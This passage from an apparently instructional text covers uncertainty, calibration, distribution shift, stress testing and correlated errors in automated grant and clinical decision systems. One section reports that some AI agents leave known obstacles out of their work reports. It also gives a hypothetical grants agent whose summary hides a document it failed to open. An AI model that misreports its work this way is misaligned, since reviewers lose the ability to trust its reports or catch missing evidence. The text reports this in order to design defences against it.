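Chow's rule also requires enough reviewers. If the agency can do only 1,180 reviews a month, it should review the applications with p nearest to 2/3, where a review saves the most. A review at p = 0.6 saves an expected 580 euros, while one at p = 0.05 saves 30. Reviewers also make mistakes, which moves both thresholds.

### What a reviewer can resolve

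A predicted probability of 0.5 that an applicant is eligible can mean two things. The system may have seen thousands of similar applications, half of them ineligible, because eligibility depends on household size, which the form does not record. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more examples of the same form will not reduce it. Or the system may never have seen this type of document, so its 0.5 is little more than a guess. More data would reduce this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty.

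One way to separate the two is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their outputs. If model i gives probability p_i and the average is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when the models agree, and the variance measures their disagreement. If all the models give 0.5, the two terms are 0.25 and 0. If half give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the terms are 0.09 and 0.16, so most of the uncertainty comes from lack of data. The method can miss uncertainty, because models trained on the same records can agree on an unfamiliar case and all be wrong.

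When the form lacks the deciding fact, a reviewer who reads the same form can only guess too, so the system should ask for the missing document or the agency should let the reviewer telephone. When the document type is new, an experienced reviewer may recognise it at once, and the decision becomes a useful training example. Rueß and Burton describe a further kind of uncertainty, "ontological", which comes from conditions that nobody thought of when writing the specification. A probability cannot express it, because it concerns possibilities that the model has no category for.

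### Conformal prediction

Recalibration improves the probabilities but gives no guarantee. Conformal prediction does give one, for almost any model. Instead of a single answer it produces a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for the grants agency with an error target of α = 5%:

1. Set aside n = 1,000 past applications with known outcomes, none of which went into training or recalibrating the model.
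2. Give each a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the true answer. With p = 0.9, an ineligible application scores 0.1 and an eligible one scores 0.9.
3. Sort the scores and find position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the cut-off is the 951st smallest score.
4. For a new application, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were true, and keep every answer whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

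If the cut-off is 0.6, an answer stays in the set when the system gives it a probability of at least 0.4. An application with p = 0.05 gets the set "eligible". One with p = 0.5 gets both answers and goes to a reviewer.

If the new application comes from the same source as the 1,000 old ones, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 951 is therefore 951/1,001, or just over 95%. This proof doesn't require a good model, but a bad one produces more sets with both answers in them.

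The guarantee is limited because it holds only on average across all applicants. Suppose one group makes up nine tenths of applicants and the sets contain the right answer for 97% of them, but for only 77% of the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is then 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. The agency has met its target, but the smaller group, perhaps people with foreign papers, faces an error rate of 23%, almost eight times the 3% rate for the larger group.

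Low base rates make this worse. Since 92% of applicants are eligible, sets that cover every eligible applicant can reach 95% coverage overall while covering only 37.5% of the ineligible ones. The method also doesn't account for costs. With a cut-off of 0.6, an application with p = 0.3 gets the single answer "eligible", although approving it has an expected cost of 300 euros and Chow's rule would refer it. Chow's rule is better for choosing referrals when the decision is yes-or-no and the costs are known. Conformal sets are more useful when there are many possible answers, as with a diagnosis.

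The usual fix for uneven coverage is a separate cut-off for each group, which takes more data. With 1,000 calibration cases, actual coverage typically differs from the target by about 0.7 percentage points, but with 100 cases it differs by about 2. With fewer than 19 cases, no cut-off can guarantee a 5% target, so every application from that group has to go to a reviewer. A stricter cut-off also refers more applications, so the people it protects wait longer. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for each individual.

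Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because new cases no longer come from the same source as the old ones. If a flood raises the smaller group's share from a tenth of applicants to half, coverage drops to 87%, even though the model performs as before on each group.

The agency can correct for this in two ways, but both have drawbacks. It can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, if it knows how the mix has changed. In the flood example, the 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 360 ordinary ones. Or it can adjust the target as it goes, widening the sets after each error and narrowing them after each success. That controls the long-run error rate, but the agency must learn outcomes quickly, and it learns of a wrong payment only at an audit and may never learn of a wrong refusal. Wider sets also lead to more referrals, and every extra 1,000 a month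 costs 20,000 euros and adds 50 files a day to the reviewers' workload.

### A heart-scan model that can decline

*Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* (Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested how much abstention improves accuracy on real ultrasound videos of the heart. The task was to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Values below 40% point to a serious form of heart failure.

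The study tested two existing models: EchoNet, trained at Stanford for this one task, and PanEcho, a broader model from Yale that produces 39 different measurements. Neither had trained on the test data, 4,010 videos of 1,208 patients at a Boston hospital. EchoNet's estimates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points and PanEcho's by 6.3. Both models tended to overestimate low values, which is dangerous because it makes a failing heart look healthier than it is.

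The errors clustered in videos where the patient had received a contrast agent to make the heart easier to see. On these, EchoNet's average error rose to 14.8 points, and it returned values between 50% and 70% almost regardless of the true value. Its training videos contained no contrast scans. PanEcho, which had probably been trained on some, had an average error of 8.3 points.

The researchers trained a second, simple model to predict the size of the error so that the models could abstain. It used a neural network's internal features to find the past videos most similar to a new one, then averaged the errors on those. If the predicted error exceeded a threshold, the system gave no estimate. The table shows the average error on the remaining examinations, using EchoNet's features for both models.

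| Examinations kept | EchoNet error (points) | PanEcho error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All, no selection | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5.62 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.45 |

Abstention reduces error, but it can require declining most cases. To bring average error down to 5 points, EchoNet had to decline 57% of examinations and PanEcho 65%, and both figures are very uncertain. Declining a tenth of cases did not reduce PanEcho's error. Some of EchoNet's gain may also have come from how videos were used. When an examination contained several videos, the selective system used the one with the lowest predicted error, while the baseline averaged them all.

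The error predictor's performance depended heavily on which features it used. When it used PanEcho's own features, keeping only the "safest" fifth of examinations left PanEcho's error at 5.58, hardly better than no selection. When it used features from a model that outlines the heart chamber, EchoNet did worse on the fifth that was kept than on all examinations. An abstention score can therefore look plausible and still send the wrong cases to people, and only plotting this kind of curve on local data will show whether it does.

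Kabra and colleagues suggest that a broader model's errors may be more scattered and so harder to predict. That would make it harder to add a referral rule to a large general-purpose model, although two models at one hospital are thin evidence of a general trend. The patients referred to a person would also differ from the rest. Those with contrast scans were more often obese, and those with poor-quality views were on average almost eight years older. A clinic that adopts such a rule should expect these patients to wait longer for a result, and should staff for that.

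### How well language models signal doubt

A language model that reads free-text applications does not automatically produce a usable probability p. Engineers can ask it to state one, ask it the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree, or let it decline to answer.

Models' **stated confidence** has improved but remains uneven. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, as people tend to be.

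One of the six sets isolates difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, models stated 34% on average when the true probability was under 10%. Over the whole set, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The chat models also gave round numbers more often (91% of the time, compared with 61%). A model that answers in round numbers will not distinguish p = 0.01 from p = 0.03, as the grants agency needs to do.

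ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 models. Someone who guesses at random and admits it, by stating 25% each time, gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was also one of the newest, so an agency cannot assume that a cheap recent model inherits the calibration of its larger sibling.

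On very hard tasks, a model's stated confidence can be far from its actual success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

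Solving nine of 87 open conjectures is a remarkable result, but the model's estimates of its success were much too high. Part of the gap probably arose because the model chose the problems itself, and a list selected for high estimates will contain many overestimates. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Recalibration helps in such cases because it can correct the estimates while keeping their informative order. However, it requires enough known outcomes from the same kind of task, and nine successes are far too few to fit a curve.

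An agency might run a small model on its own computers for privacy, but the confidence such a model states may not help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The probabilities that such a model computes for its next word separate right answers from wrong ones much better, so engineers should use them if they have access.

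Checking **agreement between samples** relies on a model's answers varying more when they are guesses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) grouped sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this gave an average AUROC of 0.79 for spotting wrong answers, against 0.69 for the same calculation without grouping. Those models are now old, and the method needs several runs per case.

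Checking whether a model gives the same answer across repeated runs has two limits that newer models do not remove. First, a model that misreads an eligibility rule in the same way every time will give the same answer on every run, even when that answer is wrong. Second, a few runs cannot support a strict threshold. If ten runs out of ten return "eligible", the model's underlying rate of answering "ineligible" could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 runs, all returning "eligible".

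**Abstention** is the weakest of the three signals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no answer, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. Training for reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average. This is compatible with the better calibration of reasoning models, because a model may report low confidence in an answer and still give it. Models also decline for reasons unrelated to doubt. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals on questions about the wording of books were due to copyright. It is safer to have the model return a confidence score and let ordinary code apply the threshold than to instruct the model to refer a case when unsure.

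Agents also report on their own work, and a probability does not show what those reports leave out. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work, so users may also meet these omissions in routine office tasks.

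An agent in a grants office might fail to open an applicant's payslip, assess the application without it, and file a summary that doesn't mention the failure. The reviewer would see a confident recommendation and have no reason to look for missing evidence. The program that opens the files can prevent this by recording every failure itself and sending the case to a reviewer, whatever the summary contains.

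### Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

The agency has to choose what to show reviewers on screen when a case reaches them. In experiments comparing the main options, more informative displays have not always led to better decisions.

Showing people a model's confidence affects how much they rely on it, but may not make their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether someone's income exceeded a given level. When participants saw the model's confidence, they followed the model more on high-confidence cases and less on low-confidence ones, as they should, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Knowing that the model's confidence is low helps only if the person has something to add, and these participants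 had no information that the model lacked. A grants reviewer is better placed if they can telephone the applicant for more information.

Expressing uncertainty in words can also help users, depending on the phrasing. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

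People interpret words for probability differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that readers took phrases such as "very likely" to mean something less extreme than the panel's definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase reduced the gap. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

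Prediction sets have worked well where there are many possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which people received either conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, or fixed-size sets with the same coverage. People with the conformal sets were more accurate. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) found that, among 2,751 participants, those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could ignore it.

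That result is reasonable for sorting images but is a poor model for deciding whether to refuse a grant. The coverage guarantee is an average, so a set can omit the right answer for a particular applicant, and a reviewer who had to choose from that set could not correct the mistake. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer given a set with both answers also learns only that the system is unsure.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2022) tested the effect of withholding a system's prediction when it refers a case to a person. The experiment used wildlife photographs and a system that deferred to people when its prediction was unreliable. It varied whether people were told that the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People performed best when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction. This makes sense because showing a prediction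 encourages people to rely on it, and the system defers when its predictions are least reliable.

For the grants agency, this suggests a screen that first shows the application and the reason for referral, such as two documents that give different household sizes, but no recommendation. After the reviewer enters a decision, the system can show its estimate as a number with a fixed phrase beside it, and prompt a second look if the estimate and the decision differ sharply. Because an uncalibrated 97% is worse than no number, the agency should show the number only if it has checked the system's calibration on recent cases.

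Most of these experiments gave online participants short tasks, and none followed caseworkers reviewing 90 files a day for months. The agency can run its own comparison cheaply by randomly assigning referred applications to two versions of the screen and fully investigating a sample from each.

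## Keeping performance on unfamiliar, poor or changed inputs

The agency set its referral thresholds using past applications. If new applications differ from those, the thresholds can be wrong even though the software runs as before and nobody is manipulating the inputs. (Deliberate manipulation needs other defences.) The right response depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the grants office |
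|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | The mix of applications | The chance that a given application is ineligible | More self-employed people apply |
| Base-rate shift | The share of applicants who are ineligible | What eligible and ineligible applications look like | News that the agency pays quickly doubles the share of ineligible applicants |
| Concept shift | What a given application implies about eligibility | Often, the applications themselves | The ministry raises the income limit |

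Statisticians also call input shift "covariate shift" and base-rate shift "prior probability shift". One event can cause several kinds of shift at once. For example, a flood changes both who applies and what missing papers mean. Missing papers are normally a warning sign, but after a flood they may only show that the applicant's home was flooded.

Base-rate shift has an exact correction, which *Shift Happens* (2021) derives from Bayes' theorem. If the base rate moves from π to π′, then

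new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

When the agency's base rate rises from 8% to 16%, the odds multiply by 2.19, and an application scored at p = 0.02 actually has a 4.3% chance of being ineligible. Approving it has an expected cost of 43 euros, while a review costs 20. Until someone corrects the scores, the agency should approve only applications with p below about 0.009.

Applying this correction to an input shift would make accurate scores wrong. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, the data alone are not enough to tell the two shifts apart. Either shift could raise the average p.

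Known outcomes can help show what kind of change has occurred. Reviewers already see every application with p near 0.3. If only the mix of applications has changed, about 30 in 100 of these should still prove ineligible. If the base rate has doubled, about 48 in 100 should. A result that fits neither suggests concept shift.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift, because no learning method can prepare for arbitrary changes in what the inputs mean. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) identifies sudden changes in the economy or in lending policy as a common cause in credit scoring. When a policy changes, the grants agency knows the new rules and when they take effect, so it can work out who would have been eligible under them, relabel its old applications and retrain. After an economic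 shock, it has to wait for new outcomes and refer more cases in the meantime.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic patient records, released a model to predict it, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's performance at the University of Michigan's hospitals, using the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes.

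Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. With an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

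Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise and not clinically meaningful way to define sepsis (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Results varied widely in outside tests of this version, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

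The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it could not show whether the model had failed. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

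Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the alerts were live and could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that counted as evidence of sepsis.

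The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold would catch fewer than 60%. Even with local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within 12 hours. The study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

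### A stress-test suite

The agency can look for such failures before release by testing the system on difficult versions of its own cases. Average scores on clean cases predict the results of these tests poorly. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that seven models did uniformly well on clean case descriptions but differed widely when the descriptions contained realistic noise. GPT-5, a 2025 model, reversed more than a quarter of its correct assessments when patients contradicted themselves.

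Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a protocol that the agency could adapt. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. A suite for the grants system might look like this:

| Test | What the agency does | Pass mark |
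|---|---|---|
| Unseen places, periods and groups | Leaves one region, season or group out of training, then tests on it | At most 1% of automatic approvals are ineligible |
| Poor inputs | Blurs scans, changes date formats, makes the benefits register time out | The same 1% |
| Missing inputs | Removes the document that decides the case | No automatic approvals |
| Rewording | Rewrites the free text in five ways without changing the facts | At most 8% of ineligible applications that need review get approval instead |
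| Repetition | Runs the same application at least five times | At most 2.7% of them get approval on any one run |

Testing on a whole region left out of the training data matters because a random test sample contains applications from the same offices and months, and on the same forms, as the training data. The system can do well on that sample by relying on local patterns that don't exist elsewhere.

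A score that doesn't change when an input is removed can be a bad sign. If the grants system still approves an application after someone deletes the payslip, for example, it probably wasn't using the payslip. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from medical questions. Models that had scored similarly with the images scored very differently without them. On one of the question sets, scores hardly fell, which suggests that the text alone was enough to answer many of its questions.

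Testers should also compare the system's reasons across repeated runs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) measures, among other things, whether the main intermediate claims agree from run to run. A system that proposes refusing the same case because of high income on Monday and because of household size on Tuesday is unreliable, even though the decision is the same.

The pass marks are based on the agency's costs and limits. The 1% pass mark in the first two tests is half the 2% at which referring an application becomes cheaper than approving it, which gives a safety factor of 2. The average under the agency's current thresholds is 0.4%, which leaves some room for groups on which the system does worse. If the system fails in one region, the agency can refer all applications from that region and release the system elsewhere.

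The threshold for rewording is based on the agency's limit of 80 wrong payments a month. The system already makes 32, which leaves 48, or about 8% of the 569 ineligible applications that reviewers see each month. The threshold for repetition is stricter because people resubmit when they add a missing document, and each submission gets a new run. If the runs vary at random, an ineligible application with a 2.7% chance of getting through on each run has an 8% chance of getting through in three attempts. Both tests count against the same 48 payments, so if rewording accounts for most of them, few are left for repetition.

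The test report should show results for the worst group, the worst condition and the two combined beside the average, because blurred scans may do little harm overall but a lot to applicants with foreign papers. Some bad results will be due to chance. If 20 groups of 100 cases all have a true error rate of 5%, there is a 73% probability that at least one will show a rate of 9% or more. The agency should therefore retest the worst group on new cases before it redesigns anything.

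### How consistent current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, made up of four versions of each of 136 tasks, and 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a task correctly on four runs each, 16 answers in total. A question answered correctly on five of six runs scores 83% on the usual measure but only 33% when four runs must all be correct.

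The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 19%. Small differences on single answers became large ones on the strict score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 points behind Astra on single answers but 29 points behind on the strict score.

If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The leading models do better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run. A single test run exposes these failures, but it will usually miss a question that the model fails on one run in six.

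These results probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original versions correctly. That figure overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four testers solved.

Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. Reading text in pictures was one of the models' weaker skills, so the agency should be careful with phone photos of payslips. Letting a model reason for longer may not solve this. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55% to 98%, but its score on visual tasks rose only from 67% to 70%. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and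 overlooked a changed detail or a false premise. A model in a grants office might similarly apply last year's income limit.

Agents have more chances to vary because they take many steps. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, and found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. The agents handled tool failures well but often did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

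The study measured consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores a perfect 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. The newest models in *Humanity's First Exam* came out after this study, and some improved quickly on the strict score. Claude Fable rose from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The exam used single questions, though, so these gains don't show that agents have improved as much on long tasks.

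### Broader data, worst-group training and input checks

Training on **broader data** is the most direct remedy for input shift. Of the two heart-scan models described earlier, the one probably trained on some contrast scans made much smaller errors on them than the one trained on none. Epic's second version also improved after training on local records, but Epic also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. More data of the old kind can be harmful after a concept shift because it reinforces the old rule.

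**Training for the worst group** minimises the highest error rate of any group. Ordinary training minimises average error, so a group that makes up a tenth of the cases has only a tenth of the influence. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 3% for the majority and 23% for the small group, and worst-group training gives 5% and 11%. Worst-group training then raises the average from 5% to 5.6%. But if a flood makes the small group half of all applicants, the average is 8% with worst-group training and 13% with ordinary training. The method is good protection when the mix of groups is likely to change in an unknown way. It requires a record of who belongs to which group and enough examples of each, and it does nothing for a group that nobody recorded.

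**Input checks** keep unfamiliar cases away from the model. Simple ones enforce the operating limits. Others measure how far a new case is from the nearest training cases and refer it to a reviewer if the distance is too large. Designers do not have to predict what will change, but the checks create extra reviews. A check that wrongly stops 5% of the 8,000 automatic approvals adds 400 reviews a month, which cost 8,000 euros. In a flood it might stop 3,000, adding 150 files a day for reviewers who normally handle 90. Input checks do not help when the rules change, because an application can look ordinary and still get the wrong answer.

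**Ensembles** combine several models by averaging their outputs or voting. This cancels errors caused by chance differences in training, but not errors that all the models make.

### Why a second model often fails with the first

Suppose the agency trains two models on the same records, and each misses 80 of the month's 800 ineligible applications. If their errors were independent, the second model would catch 72 of the 80 applications the first one missed, leaving only 8 missed by both.

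But suppose 30 of the 800 applicants have savings in a partner's name. Past auditors never noticed this trick, so the records list such people as eligible, and any model trained on the records will approve them. Each model misses those 30 plus 50 of the other 770. Even if the other errors are independent, about 33 applicants (30 + 50 × 50/770) get past both models, so the second model catches about 47 of the first one's 80 misses instead of 72.

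Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

The example corresponds to ρ = 0.35, close to the 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models of the same family, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ to 0.26. In the grants example, this would reduce the shared misses from 33 to about 27, still far more than 8. In the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

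Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and some cases are hard for all of them. In one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Buying better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

Adding more models brings little extra information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With k models and an average error correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

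k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With an error correlation of φ = 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item. The panel got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8%. People also disagree about many of these items, and several of the models were old, so the exact figures may not carry over to a grants office.

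An upper limit on the benefit of combining models is easier to measure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote cannot be right when every model is wrong. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. The 5.2% figure is based on 17 problems, but it was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models had predicted. The agency should therefore take applications it has fully investigated and count those on which all its models fail.

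### Redundancy from a different source

A second component helps more when it uses different evidence. Suppose the agency checks applications against tax records, and this check misses 20% of ineligible applicants, twice as many as the second model. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it still catches 64 of the 80 applicants the first model misses. That leaves 16, compared with 33 for the second model. But if the tax records also fail to connect applicants with a partner's savings, the check misses the same 30 people and leaves about 38. The check's value therefore depends more on whether it can make that connection than on its overall accuracy.

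Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can validate full independence between components, because some situations are hard for every design. Two components that each have an error rate of one in 10,000 therefore can't be assumed to fail together only once in 100 million cases. Bloomfield and Rushby do accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence, and that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one.

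A system can also fail when it combines the outputs of its components. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar, a laser sensor, 0.4 seconds later. But the software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never established where she was heading. For the grants agency, the safest way to combine two components is to send every case where they disagree to a reviewer. The agency can then also count how often they disagree.

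Nuclear power stations use layers of redundancy. A control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if conditions start to leave the safe range, and a simpler shutdown system, which engineers can verify, is the final safeguard. The middle layer is valuable mainly because it makes emergency shutdowns rare. In the grants office, the tax check could be the middle layer, and the daily cap on payments would limit the loss when the model and the check both fail.

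## Defending against manipulated inputs

Suppose one application in 10,000 has an odd combination of features that always causes a wrong approval. In ordinary use, this costs the grants agency about 1,000 euros a month. But a fraudster who discovers the combination can put it in every application. Average error rates are therefore a poor measure of how well a system resists deliberate manipulation, because attackers look for the rare cases and repeat them.

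### A threat model for the grants office

A threat model is a written account of who might manipulate a system and how. For each kind of attacker, it lists what they would gain, what they can see and change, and how often they can try.

| Who | What they gain | What they can change | What they can see | How often they can try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible household | 1,000 euros | Its own form and papers | The decision and the reasons for it | A few times a month |
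| Paid adviser | A fee for each success | Many clients' forms | Which wordings and papers succeed | Hundreds of times |
| Fraud ring | 1,000 euros per approval | Identities and whole sets of papers | The same, plus any leaked rules | Thousands of times |
| Corrupt reviewer or supplier's employee | A bribe | Training records, thresholds or the model | Nearly everything | Every day |

Advisers are easy to overlook. A household learns only its own result, but an adviser with 200 clients can compare their results and work out which inputs lead to better ones, perhaps without breaking any law.

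The agency can also use the threat model to work out whether an attack is profitable. If a ring spends 20 euros on each false application, it breaks even when 2% of them succeed. If the agency then requires a separate verified bank account for each applicant, and each account costs the ring another 100 euros, the break-even rate rises to 12%. With a check that stops 95% of false applications, the ring would still profit at the lower cost but would lose money at the higher one.

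Researchers who build decision systems often don't defend them against manipulated inputs. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of language models in traffic and transport. The models guided decisions or made forecasts in 25 of them, but only two studies implemented any security measure, and only one assessed vulnerabilities even partially. These were research projects, so companies that run such systems may do better.

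### Gaming the rule

Gaming means changing one's data or behaviour to get a better decision without changing what the system is meant to measure. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) model it as a two-move game in *Strategic Classification*. The institution publishes its rule, and then each applicant makes the change whose benefit most exceeds its cost.

Suppose a test has a pass mark of 50, passing is worth 10 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 1 to fake. Applicants will pay for up to ten points, so anyone with a true score of 40 or more can pass. If the institution raises the mark to 60, only applicants with a true score of 50 or more will pass, as the original mark intended.

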